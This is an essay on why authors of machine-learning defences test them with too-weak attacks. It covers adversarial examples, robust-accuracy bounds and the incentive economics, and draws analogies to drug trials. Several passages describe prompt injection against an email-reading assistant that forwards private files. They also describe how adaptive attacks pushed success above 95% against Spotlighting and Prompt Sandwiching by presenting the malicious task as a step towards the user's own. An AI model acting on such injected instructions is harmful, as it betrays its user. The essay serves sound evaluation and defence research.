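# Conflict of interest in testing defences for machine learning: why authors attack their own defences too weakly

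## How a defence is tested by attacking it

A defence, in machine learning, is a method meant to keep a model behaving correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have produced hundreds of defended models over the past decade (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). Most are image classifiers, though newer work tries to protect language models. The standard test of a defence is to attack it and count how often the model fails. The people who built the defence are usually the first to attack it, and they benefit if the attack fails. How much this can distort a published figure depends on how the test works and what its result can prove.

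### An image classifier and an assistant

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, each belonging to one of ten classes, such as frogs or trucks. A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel, and returns one of the ten labels. In the most common attack, the attacker can change each number by up to 8 and chooses the changes so that the classifier returns a wrong label. For example, the classifier may label a photograph "truck" when a person still sees a frog. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example.

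The best undefended models label 99.5% of the untouched CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. According to Bunzel, the most robust model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, has a clean accuracy of 93.6% on untouched pictures and a robust accuracy of 75.28% when an attacker may use shifts of up to 8. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

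Suppose a language-model assistant reads a user's email and can send messages on the user's behalf. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to the assistant. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads those instructions and may carry them out, for example by forwarding private files. This attack is called prompt injection. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, also calls it agent hijacking, and lists websites and code repositories as other places where an attacker can plant instructions. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to produce something its developer forbids.

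People who test assistants usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. A low rate is evidence that the defence works. Dziemian (2026), writing for the security company Gray Swan, describes a contest the company organised in which people made over 272,000 injection attempts on 13 leading models, and every model failed against at least one.

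### What the attacker is allowed to do

Neither kind of figure means much until the tester has stated a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, can change and knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without it nobody can say which experiment would show that the defence fails.

An attacker on an image classifier may want any wrong label or a particular one. For a malware filter, the only goal that matters is getting a malicious program to pass as harmless. The attacker's changes also have to be limited, because an attacker who could alter the picture freely would replace the frog with a truck, and the label "truck" would then be right. With the assistant, the natural limit is that the attacker writes the email but does not control the user's request. These limits apply to critics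 as well. Someone who defeats a defence with shifts of 12, when its authors promised resistance to shifts of 8, has learned something useful about the model but has not broken the defence.

A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can calculate how any small change to the input affects the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see what comes back. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers who see the model's scores for possible outputs from those who see only the finished text.

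Testers also choose between static and adaptive attacks. A static attack is a fixed set of inputs, often copied from earlier papers, compiled without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works.

### An attack is a search

Trying changes at random is a poor way to find the bad ones. Carlini and colleagues give the arithmetic: if a system fails one time in a billion, a tester who makes a million random trials has slightly less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker therefore searches, and for images the search has an exact form. Write $x$ for the picture, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the classifier, $\delta$ for the change and $\Delta$ for the set of changes that the threat model allows. Let $L$ be a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker wants

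$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f(x+\delta),\, y).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem this way and attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which became the most widely used method. Each step computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each number in the picture, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. The attack program moves each number by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If a number is now more than 8 from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to that limit. The program then repeats these steps from the new picture. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, needs less computation because it takes only one large step.

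This procedure is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed change. The loss has many local peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the climb from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The peaks they reached had very similar heights. They conjectured that attacks relying on gradients alone would not find much higher ones, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist.

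An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, so attacks on text cannot follow gradients directly. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless describe attacks on language models as a loop that proposes candidate texts, scores the model's responses, selects the most promising candidates, and uses them to improve the next round of proposals. The proposer can be a second language model that learns from the scores, a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines earlier attempts, or a person. Some methods estimate gradients using the numerical representation of the words, but Nasr and colleagues consider these still unreliable. They also need many queries. One well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, about a quarter of a million in total, to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Expert humans still routinely do better than the automated attacks, so a tester of language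 models cannot assume that a standard program will come near the worst case.

### Why a weaker attack gives a higher figure

True robust accuracy has a strict definition. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, define it as the fraction of inputs on which the classifier gives the correct label for every allowed change. For $n$ test pictures,

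$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for all } \delta\in\Delta\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Nobody can compute this for a network of realistic size by checking every change; the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. What a tester can do is run some attack $A$, which settles on one change $\delta_i^A$ for each picture, and count how many pictures survive:

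$$R_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i^A)=y_i\big].$$

Take any single picture. If the classifier is right for every allowed change, it is right for the one change that the attack settled on. A picture that counts towards $R$ therefore always counts towards $R_A$, while the converse can fail, because the attack may have missed the change that would have worked. Adding up over all pictures gives

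$$R \le R_A.$$

The derivation assumes only that $A$ stays within the allowed changes, so the result holds however strong or weak the attack is. An attack that leaves every picture unchanged gives the clean accuracy, and the measured accuracy falls towards $R$ as the attack improves. For the assistant, the inequality is reversed, so the measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker within the same threat model would achieve.

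Mądry and colleagues measured the effect on one CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on attacked pictures, a defence called adversarial training.

| What the attacker did | Pictures still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.3% |
| Ran 7 steps of PGD on an undefended copy and reused the pictures | 86.0% |
| Ran 7 steps on a separately trained copy with the same defence and reused the pictures | 64.2% |
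| Took one step with the network's own gradients | 56.1% |
| Took 7 steps of PGD with the network's own gradients | 50.0% |
| Took 20 steps of PGD with the network's own gradients | 45.8% |

The network and the permitted shifts are the same in every row. The two rows with reused pictures fairly measure those particular attacks when the attacker has no access to the network's parameters. For a white-box attacker, they give correct but uninformative upper bounds on accuracy. The last row is also only an upper bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later ran a stronger combination of four attacks on a CIFAR-10 network from the same group (clean accuracy 87.14%, so perhaps a different copy) and got 44.04%. For this defence, the conjecture about similar peaks held up fairly well.

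The inequality also implies that a tester who runs several attacks should count a picture as lost if any one of them succeeds on it. Averaging the accuracies loses track of which pictures each attack succeeded on. On another CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein's four attacks, run separately, left accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, an average of 47%. Together they left 29.35%, lower than under any single attack, because they did not all succeed on the same pictures.

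Measuring ordinary test accuracy involves no search. A tester shows the model pictures it has not seen before and counts the right answers. The count can be above or below the model's long-run accuracy, but the error shrinks as the number of pictures grows. With the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 and an accuracy near 87%, the standard error is about a third of a percentage point. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains that the average loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, whereas the loss under a particular attack is biased downwards from the worst-case loss. Ten times as many pictures would not remove that bias, because each would get the same weak attack. Authors can inflate robust accuracy just by ending the search for an attack early, whereas inflating test accuracy takes an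 extra step that other researchers recognise as cheating, such as tuning the model on the test pictures.

Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss under that attack. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. One cause is gradient masking, where the defence spoils the gradients the attack depends on. A good score alone does not show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak, and *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) warns of a "false sense of security" for the same reason. A second, better attack reveals part of the gap. If accuracy is 20 points lower under the second attack than under the first, the first overstated the model's worst-case accuracy by at least 20 points.

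A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a given input causes an error. The share of inputs that are correctly classified and have a certificate is a lower bound on $R$. Croce and Hein's results include one network with both a lower and an upper bound, a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Its developers had proved robustness for 93.32% of the test digits. The four attacks left between 93.97% and 96.84% of the digits correctly classified when run separately, and 93.96% when combined, so the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. The developers' own attack had left 96.38%, which is a valid upper bound but more than two points above the true value.

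Such a narrow band is unusual. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often understate robustness by a wide margin, especially when developers did not train the network with certification in mind. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof covers only the specific inputs it was worked out for. For most defences, the only usable measure of robustness comes from attacking them.

### What the attacker knows about the defence

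In computer security, a designer should assume that the attacker knows how the system works. This rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, dates from an 1883 text on military ciphers. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, arguing that a designer cannot reasonably expect to keep the method of a defence secret, even if attackers have no access to the model's parameters.

The principle lets the defender keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. For example, the defence can keep secret the new random numbers it draws for each input. A fixed list of numbers that the defender adds to the classifier's output doesn't qualify, because an attacker can find the list by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

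A static attack does not measure how well a defence resists an attacker who knows its design. The inputs are a small sample of what the threat model allows, and whoever compiled them had other defences in mind. Nasr and colleagues tested two protections against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for assistants. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to attend to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model focused on it. The static attacks that come with AgentDojo had a success rate as low as 1%, but the rate rose above 95% for both defences when Nasr and colleagues used a search tuned to each one. The successful attacks presented the malicious task as a necessary step towards the user's own, so extra emphasis on the user's task did not stop them.

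CAISI had a similar experience with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. It resisted the agency's existing hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor did. The staff then organised a red-team exercise, in which people try to break a system to test it, and developed new attacks specifically for this model. The measured success rate of the attacks "increased dramatically".

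Arguably, a defence against static attacks has some worth, because many real attackers are lazy and will reuse old material. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to such attacks necessary but say that evidence of it has "very limited utility". Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power and say they are not measuring how hard each defence is to break. A defence that only makes attacks harder may still be worth deploying, but its authors would have to report how much effort an attack takes, which a success rate against a fixed list of old attacks does not measure.

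An adaptive attack takes more work than a static one. Somebody has to understand the defence, identify where it might fail, and write and tune an attack on that part, with no fixed point at which the work is complete. When a defence is first published, its authors are best placed to do this. Carlini and colleagues ask them to switch their frame of mind completely at that stage and try as hard as they can to show that their defence does not work.

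## What kind of conflict of interest this is

Authors who attack their own defence want an accurate result, but they also want the defence to withstand the attack. In research ethics, this is a conflict of interest. Most of the literature on such conflicts comes from medicine, where a doctor who tests a drug may also hold shares in the company that makes it.

### The definition

In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary interest. The definition, which appears in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, draws on 1993 work by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. A primary interest is what the professional role is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the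 integrity of research. A secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain. The committee considers most secondary interests legitimate, within limits, and objects only when one outweighs the primary interest in a professional decision.

*Conflict of Interest* (MacKenzie and Cronstein, 2006) quotes a stricter definition, under which a conflict exists when the secondary interest does unduly influence judgement. A critic using that definition would have to show that the interest had distorted a decision before calling it a conflict. The committee's definition requires only a risk, so a conflict exists whether or not the interest has influenced anyone. Saying that someone has a conflict of interest is therefore a judgement about their situation, not an accusation against them.

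Researchers often object that money would never sway them, or that people should judge their results and ignore their interests. The committee replies that outsiders can't feasibly review the many small decisions that research involves, and that even a full review would rarely reveal the motive behind them. It adds that most people who rely on the results can't judge them, and that experts may be able to do so only after the harm is done. This last reply is weaker for defences than for drugs. An outsider with access to the model can run a better attack and prove that the published figure was too high, although that takes work and people may rely on the figure in the meantime.

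### The interests in a defence paper

The primary interest is to measure robustness as accurately as the authors can within the stated threat model. The secondary interests include publication, a career and, for a vendor, sales. MacKenzie and Cronstein list recognition, promotion and success in competing for funding as strong influences besides money. The committee adds favours to students and colleagues, which would cover a supervisor whose doctoral student needs the paper to graduate. Attachment to the idea is also a secondary interest, since someone who has spent half a year on a method would like it to work even if no job depended on it.

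Conflict-of-interest policies concentrate on money. The committee defends this focus by arguing that money is easier to measure and regulate than other interests, but says explicitly that it is not necessarily more corrupting. In defence papers, this focus misses much of the conflict of interest. A university researcher who owns no shares can truthfully declare no financial conflict. But disclosing non-financial interests would add little, because every reader can already see that the authors built what they tested.

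By this standard, nearly every scientist who hopes for a positive result has a conflict of interest. The committee therefore treats conflicts as a matter of degree. The likelihood of undue influence depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The seriousness of the harm depends on the value of the primary interest, how widely the consequences spread, and whether the person is accountable to anyone independent.

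Defence authors have unusually wide discretion because they choose the attack, its settings and when to stop. The National Academies committee observes that in clinical research, closer adherence to standard methods leaves less room for improper influence. A compulsory standard attack would limit defence authors' discretion too, but it would poorly measure what an attacker who knows the defence can do. Designing an adaptive attack requires a lot of judgement, and the authors' interest can influence that judgement at every step.

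### Fraud, error, bias and lack of skill

An author who breaks the defence, hides the result and publishes a weaker attack has committed fraud. The committee distinguishes having a conflict of interest from cases in which an interest has actually distorted someone's judgement. It treats those cases as a different kind of offence, possibly scientific misconduct, that calls for different procedures. The Embassy of Good Science's *Conflict of interest* similarly holds that a conflict does not in itself breach research integrity, but makes a breach more likely because the person has an unusually strong incentive to depart from good practice.

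Authors who attack their own defences too weakly are probably not usually committing fraud. After breaking thirteen published defences with three colleagues, Carlini (2020) wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that he did not believe any authors set out to do a bad evaluation. Good attacks take time, which authors with a deadline struggle to find when nobody requires it and the best outcome would be a negative result. The conflict of interest can also influence authors unconsciously. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* warns that unintentional bias can be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct, because biased people do not know that their behaviour has changed.

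Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and trust evidence that fits what one already believes. It can occur without a secondary interest, since a tester with nothing to gain may still expect a defence to work and take a failed attack as evidence that it does. But a stake in the result can strengthen that expectation.

An attack can also be weak because of an honest error. For example, a programmer may get a sign wrong, so that the attack lowers the loss it should raise. The conflict of interest does not cause this mistake, but it can make authors less likely to find it. When their attack fails, they have the result they hoped for, so they have less reason to check the code than if the attack had broken their defence.

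Lack of skill is a separate cause. Carlini lists the difficulty of proper evaluation as its own cause of bad results and notes that people trained in machine learning do not easily pick up the habits of security work. An incentive cannot make anyone less skilled, but it can leave them with no reason to learn how to attack or to bring in a colleague who knows how. Any of these causes can produce the same inflated figure, so readers cannot tell the cause from the figure alone.

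### Harder cases

Suppose an author breaks the defence the night before a submission deadline and then narrows the threat model to exclude the successful attack. The deadline makes an existing conflict of interest more acute. Whether the author has done anything wrong depends on what they then write. Narrow threat models are normal in computer security, and Carlini regrets that conferences reject good papers which claim resistance only to a restricted attacker. If the new limits describe a realistic attacker and the author reports the break, readers lose nothing. They might learn that the defence fell to shifts of 8 but withstood the author's attacks at 4. An author who leaves out the break is concealing a known result, which is much closer to misconduct than to a conflict of interest. Carlini points out that the defender may set the threat model but cannot choose the attack, so "attackers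 who use only projected gradient descent" is not an acceptable limit.

Another author runs the standard attack, sees it fail and stops. The measured accuracy is a correct upper bound on the defence's accuracy under stronger attacks, and the author can truthfully report it as one. Presenting it as evidence that the defence resists an attacker who knows how it works would be misleading. The author may have stopped out of satisfaction, ignorance or exhaustion. We can't tell which from the conflict of interest, which means only that stopping early was convenient.

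A company that sells the defence has a financial interest, the kind that most policies address. On the committee's criteria, its conflict can be more severe than an academic's. The money may be large relative to the firm, as in the committee's example of shares in a small biotechnology company whose value depends on a clinical trial, and the relationship lasts as long as the product is on sale. But a vendor may lose customers if someone breaks the product in use, which gives it a reason to find weaknesses first. The strength of that reason depends largely on whether customers would hear of a break.

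An author who publishes a defence and breaks it a year later still had a conflict of interest when first testing it, because the committee's definition does not depend on whether the person gave in to the conflict. The author's interests have also changed by then. Carlini argues that authors who break their own defence before publication have nothing they can publish. A year later, the original paper is on the author's record and the break may make a second one. The author may still be attached to the idea, and perhaps embarrassed, but no longer has such a clear career interest in a weak attack.

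### Drug trials with weak comparators

A company that tests its drug against a rival's has a similar conflict of interest, because it decides, among other things, what dose of the rival drug patients receive. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of such trials on newer antipsychotics, which doctors use to treat schizophrenia. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them. Two physicians judged which drug each abstract favoured without knowing the sponsors, drug names or doses. Of the 30 abstracts they rated, 27 favoured the sponsor's drug, including 19 of the 21 that had been peer reviewed.

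Some of these results contradict one another. According to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*, Eli Lilly funded five trials of its drug olanzapine against Janssen's risperidone, and olanzapine did better in all five. Janssen funded four trials of the same drugs, and risperidone did better in three. Companies may prefer to fund trials they expect to win. That could explain a high overall success rate, but it does not easily explain how each drug beat the other, unless the trials measured different things.

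Heres and colleagues then read the full reports, looking for design choices that could have favoured the sponsor. Their findings on doses are the closest parallel to how strongly authors attack their own defences.

| Comparison drug | Doses that Heres and colleagues considered effective | Doses in some of the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Risperidone | 4–8 mg a day, with 4 mg the more recent advice | Up to 12 mg a day; some trials did not include 4 mg |
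| Olanzapine | 20 mg a day as the most effective dose | No more than 15 mg a day |
| Clozapine, in treatment-resistant patients | Up to 600 or even 900 mg a day | Averages below 400 mg a day |

Higher doses of risperidone cause more side effects without working better. Two trials sponsored by its manufacturer used 2–6 mg a day, while trials sponsored by competitors consistently used more. Heres and colleagues call their analysis speculative, because only repeating a trial without the suspected flaw could show whether the flaw had changed the outcome. They found most of the flaws subtle, did not see them as attempts to mislead, and noted that sponsored trials often had better methods than independent ones.

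The 27 out of 30 also lacks a comparison, because the physicians did not rate the nine trials without company funding. A 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers drew on more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The difference is real but smaller than the antipsychotic trials might suggest. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions.

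The usual checks on a trial's quality did not explain the difference. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment). These checks could miss a poorly chosen comparator, since a trial can be properly randomised and blinded but give the rival drug at the wrong dose. Similarly, a defence paper can have clean data, enough test pictures and correct statistics, but still test its defence with a weak attack.

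### Under-tuned baselines, and the limits of the comparison

The under-tuned baseline is machine learning's version of the weak comparator. Researchers usually compare a new method with an older one, the baseline. Both have settings, such as how fast the model learns, and the researchers may try many settings for their own method but only the default for the baseline.

Suppose the authors' method and the baseline are equally good, and that the scores from different settings follow a normal distribution with the same average and a standard deviation of one point. The best of 50 settings is expected to score about 2.2 points above the average. Authors who try 50 settings for their own method and one for the baseline can therefore expect to report an improvement of about 2.2 points where none exists. If they tried ten settings for the baseline, the expected gap would fall to about 0.7 points.

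A weak attack inflates the defence's own score, because robust accuracy is measured under that attack. When a baseline is under-tuned, the new method's score can still be correct, and only the claim that it beats the baseline is wrong. Similarly, a drug trial that underdoses the rival can still report correct results for the sponsor's drug.

An attack also differs from a comparison drug in that it can be unfair only by being too weak. A comparison drug can do badly because its dose is too low or too high, so experts can argue about what would be fair. Within the threat model, a stronger attack can only bring the measured accuracy closer to the defence's true worst-case accuracy.

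A comparison drug also has a manufacturer with a reason to object to the dose and the means to run its own trial. Heres and colleagues suggest that sponsors ask the competitor for a suitable dose range. But when authors first test a defence, usually nobody involved gains if the attack succeeds. Other researchers can gain later by publishing a break, and their work is much cheaper than a new drug trial. Carlini and his three colleagues broke thirteen defences in two months. A successful attack within the threat model also shows that the original figure was too high, whereas two contradictory drug trials leave readers to work out which, if either, to believe.

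The Cochrane reviewers could compare sponsored drug trials with independent ones. Authors usually run the first attack on their own defence, so there is no comparable group of new defences that disinterested people tested first. The drug figures make it plausible that a stake in the result can affect a test's design, but we can't use them to estimate how much that stake inflates robust accuracy.

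## Why the authors of a defence gain from a weak attack

In February 2020 Carlini wrote that someone who has spent six months building a defence has "no reason to seriously try and break" it. If they succeed, they have only a negative result to show, and conferences don't accept those.

Carlini attributes weak attacks largely to limited time and does not accuse authors of planning them. In the weeks before a deadline, improving the method, running more comparisons and polishing the text all make acceptance more likely. Looking for a better attack may ruin the paper's chances, and unless someone insists on it, authors give it whatever time is left over.

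The argument has four premises:

1. The same people control the defence and the attack on it.
2. If their attack succeeds, they lose the paper.
3. A strong attack takes costly effort, and reviewers can't easily see how much effort went into it.
4. If somebody else breaks the defence later, its authors lose little.

The last premise matters because a severe enough penalty for a later break would give authors a selfish reason to look for it first.

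### The people who know the defence best

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The researchers who proposed each defence usually designed these attacks themselves and decided when they had tried enough.

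One can argue that authors should test their own defences. Nasr and colleagues advise academic researchers to spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, because its proposers are "often in the best position to find its weaknesses". They know which component makes the defence work and which earlier versions failed, while an outsider has to work this out. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that re-examined defences from a 2018 conference and spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them, whereas the original authors already had working code.

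But knowing a defence well is different from knowing how to attack. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Carlini said that breaking one defence from a leading security conference took him "an hour or 2". He goes through a long list of defences he has broken before and looks for the pattern that the new one fits, but someone who has built a single defence has no such list to draw on.

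Authors can be the people best able to find a weakness in their own defence, as the advice of Nasr and colleagues assumes, but they can also have the least to gain from finding it. Their inside knowledge may even make the problem worse, since readers will tend to think that if the designers could not break the defence, few others could. Nasr and colleagues also ask authors to publish their code and make the defence easy for other people to attack, so they don't rely on authors alone.

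### What a successful attack costs its authors

Authors who break their own defence in the sixth month could perhaps publish the break, although Carlini assumes that they would have nothing to publish.

The best support for this objection comes from *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang classified the papers cited by 16 review articles on AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Among papers from security venues, the ratio was 2.1 to 1. He argues that an attack has to work only once, perhaps on one version of one model in favourable conditions, while readers expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt. On this evidence, an author who breaks their own defence might find the attack easier to publish than the defence.

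A paper that only reported breaking its builders' own unpublished defence would be an odd attack paper. Zhang describes the usual attack paper as showing that a system people rely on rests on a false assumption. Nobody relies on an unpublished defence, so its failure is news only to the people who built it. The same break becomes worth publishing once the defence is published and others start to trust it.

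The ratio also reverses at the large general machine learning conferences. Zhang counts 0.82 attack papers for each defence paper at NeurIPS, 0.84 at ICML and 0.95 at ICLR. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke came from these three conferences. Zhang's figures cover papers cited in reviews, not submitted papers, so they don't measure how likely a conference is to accept either kind.

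Negative results about other people's work also earn little credit. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a conference track for refutations, describes a researcher who found that a new training method had beaten a badly tuned baseline. He never documented this outside Twitter, because he thought the research community would not value a paper about it. If correcting a known method earns so little credit, reporting that one's own unpublished idea failed would probably earn no more.

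A better objection to Carlini is that authors can repair a defence after they break it. If they find the break in the second month, they can change the design and may end up with a stronger defence, having lost only a few weeks. Carlini's premise is therefore most convincing when the break comes late, with the results in and the deadline close. It also applies to attacks that only partly succeed. A defence whose robust accuracy falls from 60% to 45% under attack is still a real result, but Carlini complains that reviewers reject defences whose numbers aren't amazing.

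### Effort that costs a lot and shows little

Nasr and colleagues note that large-scale human testing of language model defences is expensive; their contest had over 500 participants. Authors without the resources for this tend to reuse old attack texts or run a generic automated attack with little compute.

With image classifiers, computing is a smaller part of the work. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, listed reasons why the defence might still fail, wrote a loss function to exploit one of them, chose a method of optimising it, and repeated the process when they learned something from the attempt. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, so they had to do this analysis again for each one.

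The four people who attacked these defences took two months, which comes to less than three weeks of one person's time per defence, even if all four did nothing else. They used only tools already known in the literature, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' own authors had tried. They call the fault in the original evaluations "methodological rather than technical". This is evidence against the claim that authors test weakly because strong attacks take too much effort.

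Part of the explanation is that the work was easy for experts. A one-line change takes seconds to type, but an inexperienced author has to find the line without knowing whether it exists. Authors also have an incentive to skip the work even if it wouldn't take long, because a few weeks is a lot of time to spend on something that is likely to make them worse off.

There is better support for the claim that reviewers can't see how much effort went into an attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out that readers have few chances to spot a flawed evaluation unless they study the attack code. A defence paper reports which attack the authors ran and what accuracy was left. It doesn't list the attacks they never thought of, and a month of tuning can look the same as an afternoon. All thirteen groups whose defences Tramèr and colleagues examined had published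 their code or supplied it on request, so a reviewer could have checked it given enough time, but reviewers rarely have that much.

Some weak attacks are visible in a paper's own results, but reviewers can still miss them. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes how that conference, one of the most prestigious in computer security, accepted a defence whose own figures included a robust accuracy that no classifier could reach. Authors deciding how hard to attack have much the same incentive whether reviewers cannot see a weak attack or overlook it.

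### What a later break costs them

Conferences can do little about a paper whose defence somebody breaks after publication. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the largest machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a paper after acceptance and no procedure for attaching a correction. Nobody can compel authors to withdraw a paper, and withdrawing one voluntarily is "culturally abnormal" even when they admit the mistake. Critics have to use blogs, social media and less prominent journals. Their criticism, unlike the original paper, often hasn't passed peer review, so the authors can dismiss it until people lose interest.

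In the 2024 case, Carlini broke the defence, and its authors replied with a modified version, which he also broke. They then said that a further fix existed. He emailed them six times in six weeks asking for it and took the matter to the conference's programme chairs. Neither worked, so he published his account two weeks before the authors were due to present the paper.

Authors might also fear damage to their reputation, which may be a greater penalty than retraction. The figure in a broken defence paper may still be correct for the attack that the authors ran, and many researchers would see no reason to retract the paper. But Carlini's post is public, and a hiring committee can find it. When Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind the thirteen defences they attacked, every group that replied acknowledged that the attacks worked, which was probably unpleasant. We can't tell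 from these anecdotes whether such authors later lose jobs, grants or citations, so this premise is better supported for formal penalties than for informal ones.

A weak attack can hurt an author's reputation only if somebody publishes a break, and an author whose defence is obscure could reasonably expect nobody to try. In the podcast interview, Carlini said it was probably true that papers he had co-written had broken more image-classifier defences than all other papers combined. In 2024 he estimated that hundreds if not thousands of people could do this work, and he found it "wild" that dozens weren't racing to do it. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next such defence at a top security conference before he did. Critics also face discouragement, and several people he respects had tried to talk him out of publishing the post.

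### A small model of the choice

A small model can combine the premises. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has estimated these quantities for real authors.

Let $V$ be what publication is worth to the authors and $\pi$ the chance that their defence is breakable. If it is, attack effort $e$ finds the break with probability $p(e)$, and each unit of effort costs $c$. If they miss the break and publish, someone else breaks the defence publicly with probability $r$, and the authors lose $L$. Assume that authors who find a break honestly give up the paper. Their expected payoff is

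$$U(e) = V\,[1-\pi p(e)] - \pi\,[1-p(e)]\,rL - ce.$$

They receive $V$ unless they find a break, they risk $L$ if they miss one, and they pay for their effort in either case. Differentiating with respect to $e$ shows that a little more effort pays only if

$$\pi p'(e)\,(rL - V) > c.$$

Here $p'(e)$ is the rate at which the chance of finding the break rises with effort. If the authors find the break, they lose $V$ now but avoid an expected later loss of $rL$.

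Suppose $V=10$ and $L=20$, so that a public break hurts the authors twice as much as publication helps them. If $r=0.2$, the expected later loss is 4 and the bracket is $-6$, so more effort makes the authors worse off even before counting the work involved. If $r=0.8$, the expected loss is 16 and the bracket is $+6$, so more effort benefits them until the chance of finding something new gets too small. The bracket changes sign at $r=V/L=0.5$.

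To see how much effort this means, suppose that half of all new defences are breakable, that each week of attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.25, and that the attacker has an even chance each week of finding a break they missed in earlier weeks.

| Weeks spent attacking | Payoff if $r=0.2$ | Payoff if $r=0.8$ | Share of published defences that are breakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
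| 1 | 6.25 | 3.25 | 33% |
| 2 | 5.25 | 3.75 | 20% |
| 3 | 4.63 | 3.88 | 11% |
| 4 | 4.19 | 3.81 | 6% |

Authors who care only about these payoffs spend no time attacking when $r=0.2$ and three weeks when $r=0.8$. $L$ matters as much as $r$. If authors lose less from a public break than they gained from the paper, $rL$ is below $V$ even when exposure is certain, so no amount of outside scrutiny gives them a selfish reason to look harder.

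The model can also include the option of repairing the defence or publishing the break. If finding a break themselves is worth $B$ to the authors, the bracket becomes $(B+rL-V)$. With $r=0.2$, the first week of attacking is worthwhile only if $B$ is more than 7. The repaired defence or the attack paper would then have to be worth over 70% as much as the original defence, which is plausible early in a project.

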